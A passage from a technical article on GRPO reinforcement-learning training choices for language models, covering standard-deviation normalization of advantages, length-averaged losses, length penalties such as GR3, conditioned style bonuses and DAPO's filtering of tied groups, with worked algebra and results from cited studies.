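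These results fit the prediction, but that test used the standard deviation of the whole batch, not of each group. It therefore applies to the saturated batches described earlier, where advantages can grow much larger than in a group of eight. In a second test, Liu and colleagues subtracted the group's mean and then divided by either the group's or the batch's standard deviation. Dividing by the batch's gave clearly better accuracy at both model sizes, which they attribute to smaller gradients preventing excessive updates. Since the second test had no mean-only run, the *Tricks or Traps?* results favour the hybrid over group normalization but do not rank the mean-only advantage against either.

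### Division as a way to choose the step size

The strongest argument for dividing is about how far an update can safely move the parameters. An update follows the slope of the objective at the current parameters, but that slope changes as the parameters move, at a rate measured by the curvature. A long step is more likely to overshoot where curvature is high, so a standard choice is to make the step size inversely proportional to the curvature.

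Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove that the curvature of the success rate p on one question is at most a constant times p(1 − p), the variance of its right-or-wrong reward. Because the success rate changes during a step, they also derive a bound that holds throughout a small neighbourhood, which is proportional to the reward's standard deviation. Dividing a question's gradient by that standard deviation therefore takes longer steps where the objective is less curved. On this view, the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions is a sensible choice of step size.

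Their main theorem compares guarantees on how quickly the gradient approaches zero, with and without the division. The guarantee for GRPO equals the one for mean-only training multiplied by

$$C = 2.5 \times (\text{average standard deviation within a question}),$$

where the average covers all questions and all steps so far. GRPO has the better guarantee when C is below 1, which means an average standard deviation below 0.4. A question that the model solves 80 percent of the time has a standard deviation of exactly 0.4. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, C fell below 1 early and ended at 0.47, so the condition seems easy to meet.

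The theorem's other conditions are more demanding. Every question must have exactly one correct response, and the training code must use each question's exact gradient, not a sample estimate. The model must also be log-linear, meaning that fixed features of each response determine its probability through a simple formula. The questions must be orthogonal, so that an update for one has no effect on any other. When Ge and colleagues measured gradients during a real run, different questions were nearly orthogonal at the start but increasingly affected one another as training went on. The theorem also compares only upper bounds on the remaining gradient, so a better bound does not guarantee that a particular run is faster.

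Their experiments moderately supported dividing by the standard deviation. All the runs used the same sampling method, baseline and optimizer, with right-or-wrong rewards and eight responses per question.

- A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, learned at the same rate under every rule for the first 100 steps. By step 300, group normalization led the mean-only advantage by about 3 points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones. The gap then narrowed but did not close. Group normalization also beat division by the batch's standard deviation.
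- A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, showed the same order on a separate test. Group normalization came first, the batch's standard deviation second and the mean-only advantage last. This comparison used one random seed.
- When the 7-billion-parameter model trained on all levels of MATH, most of which it could already solve, the three rules finished within the variation between seeds.

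The ranking of group and batch divisors is the reverse of the one in *Tricks or Traps?*. The two studies used different models and problems, and neither explains the other's result. For right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation can apparently help or hurt by a few points, depending on the set-up.

None of these runs included a style bonus, and the step-size argument implies that dividing would cancel the bonus's small weight, λ. Multiplying a reward by 0.05 also multiplies its curvature by 0.05, so a rule that matches step size to curvature takes steps twenty times as long. This is the right behaviour if the aim is to reach the maximum of each question's reward quickly and the questions do not interact. Under the theorem's orthogonality condition, a strong push toward tags on easy questions could not harm hard ones. But in the example where group normalization taught a harmful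 style, the damage came from a single tendency that easy and hard prompts shared. The argument for dividing therefore excludes the situation where a designer most needs λ to keep the bonus small.

Ge and colleagues also propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that does not need the orthogonality condition. It keeps the division but picks questions for training in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards. Over many steps, the division and the sampling cancel out, so each question has the same total influence as in the plain average reward. The variant should therefore also keep a small bonus from being magnified. A question whose responses differ only in tags has a standard deviation of 0.025, so the code would pick it a twentieth as often as a question that half the responses answer correctly. The paper did not test the variant with a bonus. The code must also keep an up-to-date estimate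 of each question's standard deviation.

### Turning the division off

In TRL, the "scale_rewards" setting controls the division. The default is "group", while "batch" selects the hybrid and "none" selects the mean-only advantage. A project that reports using GRPO may or may not divide by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues, at Meta, left the division out of their final method for models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, whereas Sakib kept it when training his agents. A designer who copies a recipe or changes libraries should therefore check the line of code that computes the advantage.

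Turning off the division shrinks the updates unevenly. With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, the average update becomes about 2.1 times smaller on a question the model solves half the time, and 2.8 times smaller on one it solves 95 percent of the time. Doubling or tripling the learning rate roughly restores the push toward correctness, but not the push toward tags in all-correct groups, which was 40 times larger with the division.

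How much the learning rate needs to change also depends on the optimizer. AdamW, which Ge and colleagues used, divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so a constant factor applied to all the gradients largely cancels. But if the reward's gradient halves and the drift penalty's does not, the penalty counts for twice as much relative to the reward, and β has to be halved to keep the old balance.

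AdamW can also weaken the protection that the mean-only advantage gives. Once the model answers nearly all its training questions correctly, tags may supply most of the remaining gradient. That gradient is small, but after enough steps AdamW's running measure of gradient size also becomes small, and the optimizer enlarges the updates again. Tags still cannot outweigh correctness in a batch that contains both right and wrong answers. But when little else is left to learn, a mean-only run can end up training toward the bonus at nearly full strength, as a run with batch whitening can.

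A designer who stops dividing by the standard deviation should also reconsider the bonus weight λ, because a value that seemed to work under group normalization may have worked only because the normalization magnified it. Suppose 44 percent of groups are tied on correctness, as in Bay and Yearick's data, half the responses in each remaining group are correct, and half of all responses have tags. With λ at 0.05, tags get 84 percent as much total push as correctness under group normalization, but only 9 percent with the mean-only advantage. To match the old balance, the designer would have to raise λ to about 0.47.

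Some formats may have depended on that help, which could explain why no responses had the correct format in the tool-calling test when GRPO ran without the division. If half the responses in a group tied on correctness had the right format, the division gave format an effective weight of 2, compared with 0.33 in a group split between the highest and lowest correctness scores. Removing the division would take away this sixfold advantage. But the model had used the right format 4.7 percent of the time before training, and a weak signal alone would not reduce that to zero, so instability probably contributed too.

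If the task requires the format, for example because a parser cannot read the answer without it, the designer can set λ large enough for the model to learn the format without dividing by the standard deviation. If the format is only a preference, λ should stay below the accuracy the designer would give up for it, and slow learning is acceptable.

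## Handling response length in the loss and in the reward

Training can change the length of a model's answers in two easily confused ways. The loss may divide each token's term by the length of its response, which affects length even when the reward ignores it. Or the designer may put a length penalty in the reward, which group normalization then rescales like any other style bonus. Both can occur in a single run, and each needs a different remedy.

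### Dividing a response's loss by its own length

The original GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response, so each token gets the response's advantage divided by the number of tokens. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. The update makes both answers less likely, but it penalizes each token of the long one only a tenth as much. Among correct answers with the same advantage, it reinforces each token of a short answer more than each token of a long one.

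The exact gradient has no such division. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the gradient of its log-probability is a plain sum over tokens. Dividing that sum by the length T has the same effect as dividing the response's advantage by T. Leaving out the standard deviation and treating the group's mean reward b as fixed, one update with a length-averaged loss therefore tries to raise the average of

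$$\frac{r-b}{T}$$

instead of the average of r. With b at 0.5, a correct answer is worth +0.005 at 100 tokens and +0.0005 at 1,000. A wrong answer is worth −0.005 at 100 tokens and −0.0005 at 1,000. Correct answers still come out ahead, but the model also gains by keeping its correct answers short and its wrong ones long.

A style bonus can create length pressure in groups that would otherwise have none. With right-or-wrong rewards, an all-correct group has zero advantages, so the loss puts no pressure on length. If half the responses have the right tags and earn a 0.05 bonus for them, group normalization gives those responses an advantage of +1 and the others −1. A length-averaged loss then favours short answers among the tagged responses and long answers among the untagged, because the direction of the pressure depends on the sign of the advantage. This happens even though every answer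 is correct and the reward doesn't depend on length.

### The Dr. GRPO correction

Liu and colleagues described this effect in March 2025, in the paper that introduced Dr. GRPO, and called it a response-level length bias. The responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, had grown steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argued that the loss might have caused part of the growth.

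Liu and colleagues also looked at PPO, whose published formula sums over tokens without dividing by length. Five open codebases (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) all divided by response length, a practice older than GRPO. They guess that it came from pretraining, where developers pack text into contexts of a fixed length, so the divisor is constant. Responses in reinforcement learning vary in length, so dividing by length changes how much each response counts.

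Dr. GRPO divides the loss by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate, instead of by the response's length. It also drops the division of the advantage by the rewards' standard deviation. To compare it with GRPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained with each method on questions from MATH, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Under both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose, but after the reward levelled off, only GRPO's responses kept growing. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and accuracy was about the same. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining also produced longer answers under GRPO than under Dr. GRPO.

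The test changed both divisions at once, so it does not show how much of the difference came from length averaging. The paper's best-known result, 43.3 percent on AIME 2024 from a 7-billion-parameter model, was a record for that size in early 2025. That score reflects the whole recipe, including the choice of model and prompt template, so it does not isolate the effect of the averaging either.

### Three divisors compared

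Code can also sum the token terms over the whole batch and divide by the total number of tokens. This divides each response's terms by the average length in the batch, up to a factor shared by all responses. The table shows the push on each token in a batch of four responses, where the average length is 550 and the constant is 4,000.

| Response | Advantage | Divided by own length | Divided by average length | Divided by a constant |
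|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.0100 | +0.0018 | +0.00025 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.0010 | +0.0018 | +0.00025 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.0100 | −0.0018 | −0.00025 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.0010 | −0.0018 | −0.00025 |

Within one batch, averaging the loss over all tokens and dividing the summed loss by a constant differ only in scale. Across batches, averaging gives each token less weight when responses get longer, while dividing by a constant keeps that weight fixed. If the constant is far above the typical response length, updates become much smaller, so switching to it may require a higher learning rate.

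DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, used token averaging, which Sullivan and Koller (2026) describe in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* as the standard GRPO loss in common libraries such as TRL. The bias that Liu and colleagues found therefore mainly affects people who use older code or follow the original formula exactly.

A drawback of giving every token the same weight is that longer responses get more total weight. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, show that with right-or-wrong rewards, the total push toward correct answers and the total push away from wrong ones each grow in proportion to the average length of those answers. Wrong answers are usually longer. In measurements by Fatemi and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model averaged 3,518 tokens on correct answers to MATH problems and 11,519 on wrong ones, so wrong answers would get more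 than three times the weight. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) identifies the same problem and proposes normalizing advantages over all tokens instead of all responses, so that they sum to zero across tokens.

The gradient of the average reward is a sum over tokens, so it gives long responses exactly this extra weight, and calling the weight a bias is a little misleading. Over many samples, the extra tokens do not bias the gradient estimate. In a small sample, they can make an update noisier and mostly negative, which could still destabilize training.

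Huang and colleagues compared the rules by training two Qwen models for 500 steps on each of two mathematics datasets, with 16 responses per question. Their own rule averages over tokens separately for responses with positive advantages and those with negative advantages, then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each set. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks at each run's best point and at its end.

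| Dataset and model | Best, own length | Best, all tokens | End, own length | End, all tokens | End, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, 7B | 35.8% | 36.0% | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| DAPO-17k, 1.7B | 49.5% | 48.8% | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Polaris, 7B | 34.1% | 35.4% | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Polaris, 1.7B | 48.1% | 48.4% | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

Token averaging reached the higher peak in three of the four settings, but averaging by response finished higher in three of the four. Huang and colleagues attribute this to token averaging doing better when response lengths vary a lot, and worse when right and wrong answers differ widely in length. They count Dr. GRPO as token averaging because, although it divides by a constant, it balances right and wrong answers within a group in the same way.

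In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu and colleagues found that token averaging helped base models but did little for models already trained beyond pretraining. None of these studies gives strong evidence that one divisor leads to better accuracy than the others. A constant divisor is the simplest choice for a designer who wants any length preference to come only from the reward, and averaging over a large batch is nearly as simple.

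### How large is the effect?

In a small study from October 2026, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou tested the correction again by training the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on GSM8K's school mathematics problems for 80 steps, with eight responses per question. The standard run, with both divisions, scored 52.6 percent on held-out questions. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9 and 54.4 percent with two random seeds, leads of 0.3 and 1.8 points. Two seeds of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points, so the lead is no larger than the spread between seeds. Another variant, which replaced only the length division with a constant, did not beat the standard run on both seeds.

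Hou compared the variants on accuracy, not length. The answers were short, averaging between 106 and 136 tokens over the longer version of the standard run, so dividing by length could cause less distortion than in a run with answers of 500 and 10,000 tokens. The study is good evidence that the correction does not matter much for accuracy in a short run of this kind, but it does not test Liu and colleagues' finding about the length of wrong answers.

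*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also plays down the bias under GRPO, for a different reason. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so the pushes toward short correct answers and long wrong ones are roughly equal. They largely cancel if the model has the same length tendency for all its answers. The paper reports a stronger bias with GSPO, a variant that limits probability changes for a whole response at once and so excludes far more tokens from the update.

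### Another explanation for growing answers

Fatemi and colleagues agree that training lengthens wrong answers but dispute the cause. They object that Liu and colleagues consider only the denominator, although the sum of token terms also grows with response length. They argue that a negative advantage is enough to lengthen wrong answers. Every response ends with a stop token, and they prove that when a response has a negative advantage, lowering the probability of its stop token reduces the loss, so the model becomes more likely to keep writing at that point. A positive advantage makes it more likely to stop there.

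Their main experiment used PPO on four competition problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved, so that every response earned −0.5. As training went on, responses grew longer and the loss fell. They explain this with a formula for the average loss of a response with T tokens,

$$L \approx -\frac{R}{T\,(1-d)},$$

where R is the final reward minus the value model's prediction just before it, and d is a PPO setting, usually 0.95, that controls how quickly credit fades for tokens further from the end. If R is −0.5, the loss is about 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for 10,000, so longer wrong answers cost less.

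But T appears in this formula because their PPO code averages the loss over the response's length, the practice Liu and colleagues criticize. Only the last few dozen tokens get much credit or blame, which totals about R/(1 − d) regardless of the response's length, so T would disappear if the divisor were constant. For PPO, then, the two explanations are much the same.

The stop-token argument could explain the growth in response length without dividing by length. However, it considers one response at a time, and in a GRPO group the correct answers raise the probability of stopping while the wrong ones lower it. The Dr. GRPO runs are further evidence against it, because responses stopped growing once the reward levelled off, even though wrong answers still had negative advantages. But those runs also removed the division by the standard deviation, so they are not conclusive. A run on hard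 problems that changed only the length divisor and tracked the lengths of right and wrong answers separately would give stronger evidence.

Fatemi and colleagues also trained with GRPO on four problems the model could not solve. There was no length reward, and every response received the same reward, so all the advantages were zero and only the penalty for drifting from the starting model remained. The responses still shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because shorter responses incur less of that penalty.

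They suggest shortening answers through the choice of training problems. They trained two reasoning models further with PPO on eight problems that the models could solve at least some of the time. Over four benchmarks, the smaller model's average length fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens and the larger model's from 5,249 to 3,149. Average accuracy rose slightly for both models, but only because they improved on multiple-choice science questions. On the three mathematics benchmarks, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. A designer who finds that trade-off acceptable may not need a length penalty.

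### A length penalty among correct answers

A length penalty is a negative style bonus that subtracts λ from the reward for every token. For example, eight correct answers with lengths of 1,000, 1,100 and so on up to 1,700 tokens have a mean length of 1,350 tokens and a standard deviation of 229. The table shows four of the eight.

| Tokens | Reward (λ = 0.0001) | Reward (λ = 0.001) | Advantage, divided (either λ) | Mean-only (λ = 0.0001) | Mean-only (λ = 0.001) |
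|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.00 | +1.53 | +0.035 | +0.35 |
| 1,300 | 0.87 | −0.30 | +0.22 | +0.005 | +0.05 |
| 1,400 | 0.86 | −0.40 | −0.22 | −0.005 | −0.05 |
| 1,700 | 0.83 | −0.70 | −1.53 | −0.035 | −0.35 |

With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a thousand extra tokens lower the reward by a tenth of the value of a correct answer. With a penalty of 0.001, they lower it by the full value, so a wrong answer of 100 tokens scores higher than a correct one of 1,200. After group normalization, both penalties produce the same advantages, from +1.53 to −1.53. Subtracting only the group mean preserves the tenfold difference between them.

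The scale of the lengths also cancels. Answers of 1,000, 1,001 and so on up to 1,007 tokens get advantages from +1.53 to −1.53, so a difference of seven tokens affects the update as much as a difference of 700. A bonus for tags stops affecting the update once every response has them, but two sampled answers rarely have exactly the same length, so a length penalty almost always produces different advantages. Eight wrong answers of these lengths would get the same advantages, which teaches the model to stop sooner on questions it cannot yet solve.

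A length-averaged loss partly counteracts the penalty. In the example, each token of the shortest answer gets +0.0015 and each token of the longest gets −0.0009, so the update per token is smaller for the longest answer, which the penalty is meant to discourage. With the other two divisors, the updates per token are equal in size.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* tests a method by Arora and Zanette on a small model. The method penalizes a correct answer according to how many standard deviations its length is above the group's average. On easy questions, a confident model writes answers of nearly equal length, so the standard deviation shrinks and a single extra token can add a large penalty. After 800 steps, the model's accuracy on MATH500, a fairly easy set for it, was 76.0 or 60.5 percent, depending on the penalty setting, compared with 87.2 percent for plain GRPO. Asked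 to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, the model wrote a single line of working and got it wrong. On the much harder AIME 2024, where there was more length to save, accuracy matched GRPO's and answers still averaged around 10,000 tokens.

### Why the coefficient still matters

In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derived the cancellation for their own length penalty. They had noticed that reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep checking it. In one model's solutions to MATH500 problems, the first complete answer matched the final one 96 percent of the time, and across several benchmarks about 40 percent of the reasoning came after that first answer. Their penalty applies only to this tail. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 minus λ times the number of tokens in the tail, and a wrong one gets 0.

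When every response in a group is correct, subtracting the mean removes the shared reward of 1, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, as it does for tags, unless λ is small enough for the stabilizer to matter. Chang and colleagues conclude that tuning λ may have limited effect in such groups.

In their own test, the coefficient λ still had some effect over a whole run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 250 steps, once with λ at 0.0002 and once at 0.0005. The smaller penalty gave 4.0 percent higher accuracy and a 4.4 percent smaller reduction in length. They don't say why the coefficient mattered, but the likely reason is that not every group was tied.

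Suppose that, in the example of eight answers, the 1,700-token answer is wrong and the other seven are correct. With a penalty of λ = 0.0001 per token, the correct answers get advantages from +0.46 down to +0.29, a range of 0.17. With λ = 0.001, they get advantages from +0.95 down to −0.25, a range of 1.20. Raising λ tenfold makes the length preference about seven times as strong, whereas it had no effect when all eight answers were correct.

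Penalizing the tail alone worked well in Chang and colleagues' final runs, which used only groups containing both right and wrong answers. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 52.8 percent fewer tokens than before training, and its accuracy rose 16.3 percent in relative terms. Part of the accuracy gain may come from the test's limit of 8,192 tokens per response. On four of the benchmarks, the original model often reached this limit while still reasoning, and in 23 percent of those cases it had already written the right answer.

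### Long correct answers below the mean

With the larger penalty in the mixed group above, the two longest correct answers got negative advantages. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* analyses this problem for groups in which nearly every answer is correct. Ideally, no correct answer would have a negative advantage. The paper proves that this is impossible when all the answers are correct and their lengths differ, however weak the penalty, because the longest answer has the lowest reward and the lowest value in a set cannot be above the mean. For a small penalty, each correct answer's distance from the mean is proportional to

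$$-(\ell_i-\bar{\ell}_{\text{correct}}),$$

where ℓᵢ is its length and the other term is the average length of the correct answers. Every correct answer that is longer than average falls below zero.

As with tags, subtracting the mean is enough to cause this, and leaving out the division by the standard deviation only brings the negative advantage closer to zero. For the 1,700-token answer with λ at 0.0001, the advantage is −0.035 instead of −1.53.

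If at least one answer in a group is wrong, a weak enough length penalty can keep every correct answer's reward above the group mean. The penalty must be weaker when errors are rare. In the paper's measurements, the share of top-scoring answers with a positive advantage fell as more of the group reached the top score, even with a very weak penalty.

### Scaling the reward by relative length

The same paper proposes a remedy called Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR3. It multiplies the task reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

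$$\hat{r}_i = \frac{r_i}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar{\ell}}.$$

Here ℓ̄ is the average length in the group and α sets the strength. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so the model cannot gain reward by giving up early. A correct answer always earns more than 0. With α at 0.33, a correct answer of average length earns 0.75 and one twice as long earns 0.60. Dividing by the average length instead of the standard deviation also avoids the problem on easy questions, because the average does not approach zero when the answers become alike.

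α is chosen so that a correct answer of average length should not get a negative advantage. Several values are tested in a short trial at the start of training, and the largest one that meets this condition at least 99.9 percent of the time is kept. Unusually long correct answers can still get a negative advantage. If 15 of 16 answers are correct and α is 0.33, this happens once a correct answer is about 27 percent longer than average. If only half are correct, the answer has to be about five times as long as average.

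Rescaling does not solve the problem of tied groups. For the eight correct answers of 1,000 to 1,700 tokens, GR3 with group normalization gives advantages from +1.58 to −1.47, almost the same as an ordinary length penalty. A correct answer of average length would get about −0.04, because the scaling factor is a convex function of length, which puts the average reward slightly above the reward at the average length. GR3 therefore removes groups in which every answer has the top score.

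The table compares GR3 with GRPO without a length penalty. Each cell gives the score and the average number of tokens.

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME 2024 | 52.4, 13,213 | 57.1, 11,079 | 60.1, 7,923 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, MATH500 | 92.1, 3,994 | 92.1, 5,006 | 94.0, 1,764 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AMC 2023 | 70.8, 9,351 | 81.9, 9,917 | 81.6, 4,153 |
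| DeepSeek-R1-7B, LiveCodeBench | 37.7, 11,496 | 42.4, 10,956 | 41.6, 7,504 |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard chat | 77.2, 1,171 | 90.6, 2,343 | 92.8, 1,178 |

On mathematics, GR3 used fewer tokens than GRPO in all eight comparisons and scored higher in seven. The GR3 paper suggests that shorter answers concentrate the training signal on the steps that matter, but it does not test this separately. Shorter answers are also less likely to reach the 16,384-token limit used in the mathematics training. In the chat runs, where a learned model supplied the reward, GRPO doubled answer length, while GR3 left it almost unchanged. Those runs needed a far smaller α, 0.00133, presumably because scores within a chat group are often close together and a stronger factor would have reordered them.

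The GR3 paper also tests ordinary length penalties added to the reward. At every coefficient tested, the model quickly shortened its answers and its task reward fell. Unlike those penalties, GR3 does not penalize the length of wrong answers. Its training also leaves out groups in which length alone would set the advantages, so the results do not show how much each change contributed.

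## Conditioning the bonus and filtering tied groups

GR3 rewards brevity only when an answer is correct, and it excludes from training any group in which every answer has the top score. Both methods also work for tags, tone or any other style bonus. They keep the division by the standard deviation but change which differences between responses are divided by it.

The table shows the effective weight of the tags under group normalization for groups of eight responses, half of them tagged, with λ = 0.05. In the mixed group, half the answers are correct, and tags are equally common among correct and incorrect answers.

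| Remedy | All wrong | Mixed | All correct | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.00 | |
| Conditioned bonus | 0 | 0.10 among correct answers, 0 among wrong ones | 2.00 | Training runs with a large length reward |
| Filter on correctness | discarded | 0.10 | discarded | Training runs, none with a small bonus |
| Filter on total reward | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.00 | Algebra only |
| Conditioned bonus and filter on correctness | discarded | 0.10 among correct answers, 0 among wrong ones | discarded | Training runs with length penalties |
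| Standard deviation of at least 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Algebra only |
| Cap of 0.05 on the bonus's part of the advantage | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Algebra only |
| Bonus withdrawn | 0 | 0 | 0 | One study of agents |

### Paying the bonus only for correct answers

A conditioned bonus pays only when the task reward reaches a threshold. In the GDPO paper, Liu and colleagues define it in a form that, for a style score s, a task reward t and a threshold τ, amounts to

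$$\tilde{s} = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } t \ge \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With right-or-wrong rewards and τ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 with or without tags. All rewards in an all-wrong group are then equal, so the group drops out of the update and the model no longer learns to prefer wrong answers with tags. In an all-correct group, every response meets the condition, so the tags keep their effective weight of 2.

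Those all-correct groups can be enough for the model to learn a style that lowers its accuracy on hard prompts. In the earlier example of such a style, conditioning the bonus reduces the style's normalized total only from +1.53 to +1.52, so the model still learns it.

Conditioning helps more with per-component normalization. In the earlier group of 16, half the answers were correct, and one correct answer was the only response without tags. At equal weights, that answer got −2.87, far below the wrong answers. With a conditioned tag reward, it gets +0.12 and the wrong answers get −1.88, because both now have the same tag score. A correct answer can't fall below a wrong one for lack of tags, whatever the tag weight.

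### GDPO's tests of weights and conditions

Liu and colleagues first tried to protect accuracy by lowering the weight of the length reward, which responses earned by staying within 4,000 tokens. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with a correctness weight of 1 and a length weight of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. They then repeated the runs with a length reward that only correct answers could earn. Each cell gives accuracy on AIME and the share of responses over the limit. Before training, accuracy was 55.4 percent, and 85.6 percent of responses were over the limit.

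| Length weight | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

With the plain reward, lowering the weight hardly changed the share of long answers until the weight reached 0.25. Liu and colleagues argue that the model learns the easier goal first, and that only a large difference in weight can offset this. Under GRPO, normalization also cancels the weight in groups that tie on correctness. But GDPO applies the weight after normalizing and was almost as insensitive to it, so cancellation can't be the whole explanation.

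Even the smallest weight in the sweep, 0.25, is well above what a designer would choose for a tie-breaker, such as 0.05. At 0.25, even under the raw reward, exceeding the limit increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 25 percentage points.

Conditioning had a clearer effect. At equal weights, it raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, but the share of responses over the length limit also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Across all five test sets, average accuracy rose from 68.8 to 70.4 percent and the share of long responses from 0.2 to 4.9 percent. Early in training, the model's correctness reward also dipped less. This fits the algebra, since a plain length reward trains the model to give short wrong answers to questions it can't solve, and conditioning removes that incentive.

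GRPO's average accuracy stayed at 68.3 percent when the length reward became conditional, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the looser limit did not improve GRPO's answers. But in their sweep of reward weights, GRPO with the conditional reward at a weight of 0.25 averaged 70.6 percent, close to GDPO's 71.2, though 20.2 percent of GRPO's answers ran over the limit, compared with 13.8 percent of GDPO's. Making the reward conditional also made its weight work more as intended, as lower weights gave more long answers under both methods. All of these runs used one model.

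The paper's coding tests also used a conditioned length reward, but no coding run used an unconditioned one, so the tests don't show what effect the condition had.

### When few answers are correct

Verma adopted conditioning after an additive reward failed. His search agent received separate rewards for answer accuracy and search behaviour. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. He argues that retuning the weights only replaces one such exploit with another, because the agent still receives the behaviour rewards when its answers are wrong.

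He then multiplied the behaviour terms by a gate, F1 × σ(F1), where F1 measures the answer's overlap with the reference from 0 to 1 and σ is the logistic function. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 at an F1 of 1. Verma reports that the exploitation stopped. In a later run without the gate, the agent did worse but did not collapse, so he credits the gate with improving learning, not with preventing collapse. These results come from one person's runs on one task.

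The main advantage of a smooth gate over a hard threshold is that it gives partial credit to nearly correct answers. Verma prefers it partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that is a weak reason, since policy-gradient methods differentiate the model's log-probabilities and treat the reward as a plain number. The drawback of a smooth gate is that group normalization can undo its scaling. If all eight answers in a group tie at an F1 of 0.1, the gate multiplies every bonus by 0.052, but dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels that factor, just as it cancels λ. A hard threshold would have removed the bonus from this group.

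Conditioning also fails when almost no answer is correct, because the model then almost never gets the bonus. For such tasks, Verma suggests fine-tuning on examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier questions. If the parser can read only tagged answers, every answer graded correct already has tags, so a conditioned format bonus can't teach the format. The designer then needs an unconditioned bonus at the start of training or a model that already uses the format.

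### Keeping only groups with right and wrong answers

All-correct groups need a different remedy, and the common one comes from *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Its dynamic sampling generates more groups than an update needs and keeps those that satisfy

$$0 < \text{number of correct responses} < G.$$

The method keeps sampling until the batch is full. This was meant to make training more efficient, because as the model improves, more groups tie, so fewer prompts contribute to the gradient and the updates become noisier.

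The same filter also limits the effective weight of a style bonus. Every remaining group of eight has a task reward with a standard deviation of at least 0.33, so a 0.05 bonus has an effective weight of at most about 0.16. Cutting λ tenfold then cuts the weight about tenfold in every group that the model trains on. In the example of the harmful style, the filter discards the easy prompts and leaves only the hard ones, which discourage the style. The limit is higher for larger groups. In a group of 64 responses, one wrong answer is enough to keep the group, and the weight can reach about 0.4.

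*DAPO* tested the filter, which it calls dynamic sampling, on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with 512 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt. It added its techniques one at a time, and adding the filter last raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50 percent. A reproduction in *Recipe* (2025), the DAPO documentation for the open-source library verl, found a smaller gain, from 50 percent without the filter to 52 percent with the full method.

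*DAPO*'s reward already included a length penalty when the filter was added. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and the penalty grew from 0 to 1 as response length rose from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens. Suppose all 16 responses in a group are correct, one is 18,432 tokens long, and the rest are under 16,384. The long one earns 0.5 and gets an advantage of −3.87. The filter discards this group, so part of the gain could have come from removing such advantages. Neither set of runs separates this effect from the gain in efficiency.

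### What the filter has to test

This protection depends on filtering by correctness. *DAPO*'s condition discards the earlier group of eight responses, four of them with tags, because all eight are correct. But the total rewards are 1.05 with tags and 1.00 without, so a filter that keeps any group whose total rewards vary would keep this one, and the tag bonus would have its full effect.

Filtering on total reward can be worse than no filter. Suppose 44 percent of groups are tied on correctness and 95 percent of responses have tags. A tied group of eight has a 34 percent chance of including at least one response without tags, so groups that differ only in tags make up 15 percent of an unfiltered batch. The filter removes groups whose responses all have the same total reward and refills the batch, which raises that share to 21 percent.

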